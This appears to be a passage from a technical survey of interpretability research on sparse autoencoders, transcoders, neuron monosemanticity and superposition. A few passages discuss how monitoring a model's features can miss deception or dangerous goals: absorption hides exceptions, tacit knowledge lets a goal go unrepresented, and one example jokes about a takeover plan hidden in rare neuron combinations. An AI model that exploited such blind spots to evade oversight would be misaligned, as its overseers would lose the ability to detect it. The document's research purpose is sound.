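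One feature in this SAE was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had not been trained on images. It activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

Templeton and colleagues tested what the feature does by fixing it at ten times its highest normal value while Claude answered questions. Claude then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labelled the feature using only the texts that activated it, so the change in behaviour was independent evidence for the label.

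Another feature was active on errors in computer code. It responded to divisions by zero and to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the error. A third feature was active on functions that add numbers. Raising its activation made Claude answer 3 instead of 2 for a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

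These are some of the clearest cases in which a feature's effect matches its meaning. But Templeton and colleagues picked them for being easy to interpret, and setting a feature to several times its normal maximum does not show how Claude uses it in ordinary conversation. They also found features for deception and dangerous content, and warned against reading too much into them. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, whether or not the model itself lies.

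### What the reconstruction leaves out

If an SAE captured everything that a layer represents, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions would not change the model's predictions. When Bricken and colleagues made this replacement, their model kept 79 per cent of the benefit that the MLP provides. With their largest SAE, which had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 per cent.

These percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are, because the last improvements in a language model's predictions take by far the most compute. In 2024, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI therefore measured the damage as lost training compute. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. By this measure, the SAE's features miss much of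 what makes a large model better than a small one. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain in accuracy would take more of them.

### Splitting and absorption

Making the dictionary larger adds rare features and also splits existing ones. Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third responded to base64 that contained ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only when they decoded its examples. The next larger SAE had many more base64 features, and one dictionary contained over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

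Bricken and colleagues compare small and large dictionaries to coarse and fine views of the same thing. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features and that a small dictionary summarises groups of similar ones. If they are right, splitting is harmless, but it makes the number of features in an SAE a poor guide to the number of concepts in the model.

The sparsity penalty can also produce features that do not match how the model builds its activations. In an earlier example, being in French added (3, 4, 5) to the activations and being a question added (3, 4, −5), so a French question had activations of (6, 8, 0). Rebuilding this vector from the two original directions, scaled to length 1, takes a total strength of about 14, split equally between them. A single entry in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) needs a strength of only 10. An SAE with a spare entry can lower its loss by using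 that entry for French questions. Its "French" feature is then inactive on French questions, even though the model represents them as French.

David Chanin and others found that features for the first letter of a word can fail to activate on some words with that letter, which they called absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with S was not active on "short", because a feature specific to that word represented its first letter instead. Someone who used the S feature as a detector would have no warning that it missed "short". Absorption is a particular problem for safety monitoring, where the rare exceptions may be the cases that matter.

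### Do two training runs find the same features?

Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their transformer from different random starting weights, then trained an SAE on each. They matched each feature in one SAE with the most similar feature in the other by comparing activations on the same text. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that the features are more than artefacts of the method.

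A stricter test keeps the language model and the training data the same and changes only the SAE's starting weights. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only around 30 per cent of their features. The unshared features may still be meaningful, since each SAE may have found a different part of a longer list. But no single run finds every feature, so a researcher who finds no feature for a concept can't conclude that the model lacks the concept.

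### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether good labels show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. These copies can't have learned any concepts, but for the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions were about the same.

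A further control explains part of this. The scores fell to near chance when each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred. In the random copies, a token has the same embedding every time, and the random layers preserve much of this information. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that responds only to the word "span", for example, and the label "the word 'span'" will get an excellent score.

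Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random copies. The usual score did not detect this difference.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer model by shuffling its weights. The resulting features mostly responded to single tokens or to collections of text that made no sense to the researchers, and their labels scored clearly lower. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. They cite work by Adam Karvonen and others in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one.

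The random control weakens high average label scores as evidence about a model, but not the experiments in which researchers changed a feature and the model's text changed accordingly. An SAE trained only on activations gets no information about what later layers do with them, so it could not have copied a sensible effect on the output from the training text.

### SAEs against simple probes

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on requests unlike its training data. Probes limited to a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give SAE research a lower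 priority, though it did not call the method useless.

The probe has an advantage because it can use any direction in the activations, whereas the SAE's features come from training that doesn't target harmful requests. Reconstruction also discards information that the probe may need. A similar contrast had appeared in Othello-GPT, where Robert Huben reported in 2024 that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board features. Linear probes trained with the right labels could read nearly the whole board.

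Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and others replied in 2025 that SAEs are the wrong tool for this. A probe is the obvious choice when someone already knows the concept and has labelled examples. SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label. The feature for base64 that encodes ordinary text is an example, since it is hard to imagine anyone building a dataset to look for it.

This defence is reasonable, and it lowers the standard an SAE has to meet. An SAE used to suggest hypotheses can miss many features and still be useful, because researchers can test each suggestion with new examples, a probe or an intervention. Such omissions would, however, make it unsuitable for certifying that a model contains nothing dangerous.

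### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates an MLP block, predicting the block's output y from its input x:

ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each transcoder feature has an input vector, which determines when it is active, and an output vector, which it adds to the result. Neurons work similarly, but a transcoder usually has far more features than the block has neurons, and only a few features are active at once. Researchers can use the two vectors to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next, and the attribution graphs in a later section depend on this tracing.

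Imitating the block looks harder than rebuilding its output, because a transcoder, unlike an SAE, isn't given the vector it has to produce. A transcoder has to find both features that add up to the right output and the conditions under which each feature occurs.

### A model with known features

Methods for finding features are hard to compare when nobody knows the correct features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) address this in *Sparse Transformer* with a small language model that has TopK built into its MLP blocks. It has five layers, a residual stream 256 numbers wide and 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only eight can be active for each token. Each block's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are designed to find. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by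 GPT-4.

Its neurons were also much easier to label than those in ordinary models. Given only a neuron's label, a language model recognised the passages that activated the neuron with 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 66.7 per cent for those in one with the same number of neurons. The neurons also seem to have recognisable roles in prediction. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95 per cent of its usual probability. One of them responded to hunger, and reversing its activation made "eat" much less likely.

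Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of the middle layers, giving each the correct number of features and the correct k. They then searched each dictionary for the vector most similar to each neuron's output vector.

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average cosine similarity to the closest true vector | 0.465 | 0.709 |

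The best match among 8,192 random directions in a space this size would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24. The SAE did better than chance, but most of its features were not the true ones, even though the experiment met all the assumptions SAEs rely on. The true vectors were a possible solution, but training produced other vectors that reconstructed the output almost as well. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

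The transcoder might have outperformed the SAE only because it has the same form as the block it imitates. When Korznikov and colleagues tried other values of k and two other kinds of sparse network, the transcoder's similarity to the true vectors was always at least 1.5 times the SAE's. But all of these variants are closer to a Sparse Transformer block than to the gated blocks of most current models, in which many neurons are active at once. We don't know how much of the advantage carries over to those models.

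It is also uncertain whether the model's neurons are features in the full sense. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build interpretable models by limiting how many neurons could be active, but gave up because the neurons remained polysemantic. To show why, they considered a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always has to split its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

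The high label scores suggest that this happens less in the Sparse Transformer, perhaps because children's stories contain fewer concepts. But the test favoured passages with strong activations, and Heap and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on label scores alone. This question does not affect the comparison between SAEs and transcoders, which concerns only the vectors and not their meaning.

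In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and the verbs that follow "they". The dense neurons' weights resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled comparison, so the mixing was not arbitrary. Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons in a network that handles real text. The experiment does not show that ordinary models get theirs in this way, because they are not trained to imitate a larger sparse network.

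### Is there a list of features to find?

All of these methods look for a list of features, but such a list may not exist. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, makes this objection. It challenges the combination of the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all or nearly all of their features as directions, and the assumption that each direction stands for one simple concept that people can understand in isolation. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

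The essay questions whether the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with nine entries, such as "red circle" and "blue square", would look more detailed than one with six, but it would hide the fact that the model combines separate directions for colour and shape. Feature splitting might reveal finer concepts, or the dictionary might be memorising combinations like these.

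Some directions may also have a clear function in the model's computation but no meaning that shows up in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a model might use something similar. Labels written from the passages that activate such a feature would probably make little sense.

The most far-reaching objection is that a model can know something without representing it anywhere. The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program might follow the rule for moving knights because many small mechanisms together produce legal moves, even though no feature represents the rule. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations rated it above the alternatives. The program then represents its decision but perhaps not the reasons. Similarly,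 a system could consistently pursue a goal that no direction in its activations represents.

This matters most for the proposal to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. If some knowledge is tacit, the model could still be dangerous even if the list were complete and every feature on it passed the check. The essay does not reject SAEs, which its author uses at work. Many concepts have their own directions, and a researcher who finds a direction for deception has learned something even if the list is incomplete.

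Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, a question that is hard to settle by experiment. In the discussion below the essay, its author argues that if a fixed list of features existed, SAEs should converge on it as they grow, and knows of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. The Sparse Transformer weakens this argument, because its list of output vectors exists by construction and an SAE of the right size still failed to find it. The failure of SAEs to converge in ordinary models may therefore reflect a limitation of the method.

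## Does one neuron stand for one concept?

SAEs and transcoders became popular because most researchers thought individual neurons were too muddled to study. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to produce some of the evidence he now rejects. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

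### The early evidence

In 2020, Chris Olah and others published *Zoom In*, a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. One of its neurons, 4e:55, activated on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and his co-authors saw no connection between the two and called the neuron a clear case of polysemanticity. As an example of superposition, they described a circuit in which the network seemed to detect cars in one layer and then spread this information over neurons in the next layer that otherwise responded to dogs.

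Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability on a scale that went up to 14. That same year, Bills, Cammarata and others at OpenAI had a language model label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, and scored each label with the simulation test from the previous section. By their most generous measure, only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable.

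A neuron may score low in such a test because it responds to a mixture of things, because the labelling model missed what the examples have in common, or because the scoring model made poor use of a good label. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* evaluated neurons without relying on automatic labels. It compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with the directions along which the network's activations vary most. The most important directions explained the network more completely than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found the directions easier to interpret.

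### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata looked again at the cat-and-car images for a single property they might share. He proposed a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

This explanation makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also activates on pool tables, but not on the face of a Dobermann or the shell of a snail. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it responds to the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit it. A careful test would also have to measure how many V shapes the neuron misses, which these examples show less clearly.

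Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The neuron's activation alone therefore doesn't show whether the image contains a cat or a car, so a later layer would have to combine it with the activations of other neurons, perhaps one for fur and one for wheels. A neuron can thus detect a single feature that people can describe, even though the network's code for "cat" is distributed over many neurons.

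He also now regards the circuit with the dog neurons as ordinary generalisation and composition. If the network had stored the car concept across those neurons, some later neuron would have to read out that combination, and he says that none does. The circuit was the only example he and Olah ever found, and he knows of no other published one.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons do respond to several things with no obvious common property. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it first detected, then things related to those, as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

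Superposition and recursive generalization can produce neurons that look similar, but they predict different combinations of features. Under superposition, a network puts two features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so the combination reveals almost nothing about either feature. Under recursive generalization, each new use of a neuron is close to an existing one. *I Can See Everything* quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that activated mostly on "pr" but also on some base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the web addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

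This explanation could fit almost any neuron, since a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two topics. It is more convincing when researchers watch the neuron during training and see each new association develop from an earlier one. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and reports that they expanded to reasonable, related concepts. As a control, researchers could mix examples from unrelated neurons and count how often people still find a chain that connects them.

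In his other main experiment, he changed the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He judges 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in the retrained network to be easy to interpret.

He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks resort to superposition when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed the most unrelated things, but they didn't.

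This is good evidence that a lack of neurons doesn't have to lead to arbitrary mixtures. But it concerns one family of image models, and a retrained network can't show what the original network's neurons were doing. The result fits an earlier finding about language models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the activation function in the MLP blocks with the softmax linear unit. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, this substantially increased the share of neurons that looked interpretable in blinded tests, with little or no loss in performance. The readability of neurons seems to depend partly on design choices made for other reasons.

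### Counting neuron poles

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A neuron's activation is the product of a gate value and an up value, and each sign it can take is called a pole. Suppose a neuron's gate row is (1, 0) and its up row is (0, 1). The input (4, 4) gives a gate value of 3.93 after Swish and an up value of 4, so the activation is 15.7. The input (4, −4) gives −15.7. The two inputs are at right angles, so they can represent very different things. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found the same pattern in real models. For strong activations, the direction that matters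 is the sum of the gate and up rows at one pole and their difference at the other, and these two directions are approximately at right angles.

There is good reason to treat a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, but doing so makes the results look cleaner. Suppose each of ten neurons represents one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated concept when it is negative. All 20 poles would then count as representing a single concept, even though every neuron represents two.

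The percentage also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. This table uses invented numbers to show how two reasonable rules can lead to different conclusions about such a neuron.

| Activation | Number of tokens | Subject of the text |
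|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 50 | The Titanic |
| 4 to 8 | 150 | Other voyages |
| 1 to 4 | 800 | Steam engines and other technology |

If we count only activations of at least 80 per cent of the maximum, all 50 tokens are about the Titanic. If we count the strongest 20 per cent of active tokens, there are 200, and three quarters are about other voyages. We then have to decide whether the Titanic and other voyages are one subject or two. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on these choices. When he considers only strong activations and asks whether the combination is arbitrary, about 97 per cent of poles pass, though he describes these samples as relatively small.

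Measuring tools can also make a neuron's role seem more mixed than it is. An automatic tool had attributed unrelated roles to the Titanic neuron, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" would come next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata in effect replies that the exact score matters little. He included a score because early readers felt lost without it, and he cares more about why several things share a neuron.

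Both positions seem reasonable because they concern different uses. Whether neurons combine things for a reason matters a great deal to someone studying how networks learn. But for someone using the Titanic neuron to detect mentions of the Titanic, its response to an article about steam engines is a false alarm, even if there is a good reason for it.

### Why 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable

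In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against reading the two figures as a rise in the share of interpretable neurons from 1.7 to 90 per cent in three years. The OpenAI project studied GPT-2 XL, while the new audit studied Qwen3-32B, a much larger and more recent model. The 1.7 per cent is the share of neurons whose labels could predict their activations, whereas the 90 per cent is the estimated share of poles that have one main job. A neuron could have one main job and still have a label too vague to predict how active it is on a given word.

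A better comparison uses the same model. Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports that he found that about 70 per cent had just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Because the weights of GPT-2 XL haven't changed since 2023, the difference between 1.7 and 70 per cent must come from the tools and the criteria. To learn how much comes from each, researchers would have to apply the old scoring method to the new labels.

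### What neurons do in the computation

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its MLP blocks into experts. Cammarata co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check on his essay, but it replaces some of his judgements with measurements.

To test how many neurons matter at a time, they first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero in each layer, among the experts that the model had chosen. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or, for negative ones, below the 3rd. These results give some reason to ignore weak activations when labelling a neuron, although OpenAI's tests of SAEs on GPT-4 showed that a small increase in error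 can be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute.

Tigges and colleagues next grouped each neuron's activations by what the neuron was doing rather than by how similar the texts were. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then clustered these small circuits and called each cluster a mode. One neuron mostly responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect, though the researchers state that some neurons are polysemantic.

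Finally, they had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is fairly easy, since most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. The researchers also used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is stronger evidence for the descriptions, because a description of an accidental property of the examples would be unlikely to produce such texts.

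The most demanding test replaced a neuron's activations with ones that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. Tigges and colleagues report a score of 73 per cent for strong activations. The score is the error that the replacement undoes, as a share of what the best possible replacement would undo. For example, if removing a neuron raises the error by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would undo 0.008 of that, a replacement that undoes 0.0058 scores 73 per cent.

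Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The missing 27 per cent is relevant to this objection. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Tracing circuits partly addresses this concern because it examines combinations of neurons. Cammarata also expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain, as in a crossword. But ruling out a dangerous mechanism requires knowing about rare combinations, and averages over ordinary text reveal little about those.

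The choice of text raises a related difficulty, because a neuron can have one mode on everyday text and another on the unusual prompts that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both of Goodfire's publications, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that developers had not foreseen.

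### Neurons classified by their output

Most labels describe the texts that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name John as the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An existing automatically generated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

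In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Each case is a single use of a neuron, so this doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning. It is also still unclear what counts as one concept. The two Johns share only a name, so the John neuron has one function if it produces a word and two if it represents a person.

Shone and Dunlap also investigated the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

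In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They selected neurons by their labels and effects, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

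### Neurons in circuits and transcoders

Some of the evidence for neurons is older than Cammarata's essay and comes from other groups. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE features. A circuit is sparse if it has few parts, and faithful if those parts are enough to reproduce the behaviour. Earlier work seemed to show that circuits needed far more neurons than SAE features, partly because it counted the coordinates of an MLP's output as neurons.

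Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for individual neurons among the features of 13 transcoders, which other researchers had trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both closely match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

Neuron features were rare in the early layers of the Gemma models. In the late layers, they made up between 5.9 per cent of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37.1 per cent in the largest. They accounted for 57.9 to 82.8 per cent of all feature activations there, because they were active much more often than other features. A researcher who uses a transcoder to study a late layer is therefore often looking at individual neurons without realising it.

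Neuron features were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both members of a pair.

| Size of the dictionary | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

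The largest dictionary has about 30 times as many entries as the smallest but only slightly over twice as many reproducible features. The number of reproducible features is also close to the number of neuron poles in the layer, which is 20,480. More than half of the reproducible features in the largest dictionary don't match any single neuron by this criterion, so the similar counts don't mean that the two sets are the same.

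Another test compared the transcoder with the real MLP block by measuring how each part of the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. The full transcoder's responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone did just as well, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Many of these remaining features had barely moved from their random starting directions during training. They improve the reconstruction, but it is doubtful that they reveal much about how the block works.

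These results show that neurons are natural units of an MLP's computation. This is somewhat expected, because an MLP's output is by construction a sum of contributions from its neurons, so copying some of those neurons helps another network learn to imitate the MLP. The results don't show whether each neuron has one meaning.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested this by checking how easily the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the whole range. Like the Titanic example, this suggests that many neurons respond to one concept when they activate strongly and to a mix of concepts when they activate more weakly.

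Neurons also lacked some fine-grained concepts. The researchers collected 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each, chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The text on which each unit was most active contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons still detected the phrases well, with an average AUROC of 0.988, which is possible because a neuron can be reliably active on a phrase and even more active on something else.

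Gurnee and colleagues' three "social security" neurons fit this pattern. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons, and in one of them, Gemma 4 26B A4B, 20.1 per cent of phrases had a matching neuron. But Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model itself represents every phrase that has a transcoder feature.

The study's clearest case of real polysemanticity is a prompt asking Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In the layer examined, the model had no neuron for red and instead used three neurons that each also responded to other things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red.

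### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs for a single prediction, but only in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai looked for the smallest share of neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the prediction error by more than 2.9 per cent.

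This share fell with size in all four families of dense models (models without experts). In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
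| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai present this as evidence against clean networks, but they measured how many neurons a model needs and not what the neurons mean. Cammarata's claim that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, could be true as well. A model with a separate neuron for each kind of car may well need more of them to describe a street than a model with one neuron for all cars. The results do show that clear neurons would not make a large model simple. A full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons.

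Circuits can be much smaller because they cover narrower tasks. Arora and colleagues' circuits only had to preserve one choice, such as between a singular and a plural verb, while the neurons in the test of 23 models had to preserve the quality of predictions on text in general.

The same study raises two doubts about the model that Goodfire tested. In that model, one shared expert is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it out when they selected neurons. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together instead reduced the share needed to 12 per cent.

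The other doubt is that the router, which decides which tokens each expert receives, may make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sent an expert nothing but French text, every neuron in it would look like a neuron for French. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. But inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the result may differ because the router depends much less on which token it receives. It also hasn't yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

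### Superposition in the residual stream

Superposition would remain even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a model has neurons, and Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, has argued that superposition occurs there rather than in the MLP neurons.

The two can differ. For example, suppose a two-dimensional residual stream holds three features, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Three ReLU neurons each read along one of these directions.

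| Active features | Residual stream | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stream is in superposition, since it holds three features in two dimensions. Yet each neuron responds to only one feature, because the ReLU removes the negative interference from the other two. The neurons fail only when all three features are active, which is rare if features are sparse.

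The sizes of real models make such an arrangement plausible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 10,000 neurons for each dimension of its residual stream. If 1 per cent of these neurons each added a distinct feature to the stream, there would be about 100 features per dimension, and their directions would have to overlap.

Methods that take apart the residual stream would then remain useful even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because the stream itself would have no ready-made units. Templeton and colleagues' feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, came from an SAE on the residual stream. Researchers might not need such methods if they could trace everything in the stream back to the neurons and attention heads that put it there.

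Some evidence also suggests that there is no strict division between neurons that each represent one concept and a residual stream shared by many. The three neurons for red in Gemma 3 4B jointly represented one concept, and the "social security" neurons may have done so too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's small networks showed that neurons can compute in superposition, but it is not yet known how much language models do this.

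Parameter decomposition could help to answer this, because it looks for separate computations in the weights without assuming that each belongs to one neuron. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. If the input matrix of a block with 1,000 neurons needed 3,000 components, the block would be carrying out more computations than it has neurons, so some neurons would have to take part in more than one. If about 1,000 were enough, that would support Linsefors's view.

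The matrix that carries the results back to the residual stream is a less reliable guide. Even if its neurons were in superposition, a network might not use a separate component to read out each shared computation, because that would add a lot of noise. The number of components found also depends on how strongly the method favours using few at a time, much as an SAE's features depend on its sparsity penalty.

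## What shapes do related concepts form, and do different models form the same ones?

A single direction suits a concept that can be more or less present, such as text being in French. The days of the week don't fit on a line as well, because they repeat. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, the two are as far apart as possible, even though Monday comes right after Sunday. Placing the days on a circle solves this but requires a second dimension.

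Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees further round.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
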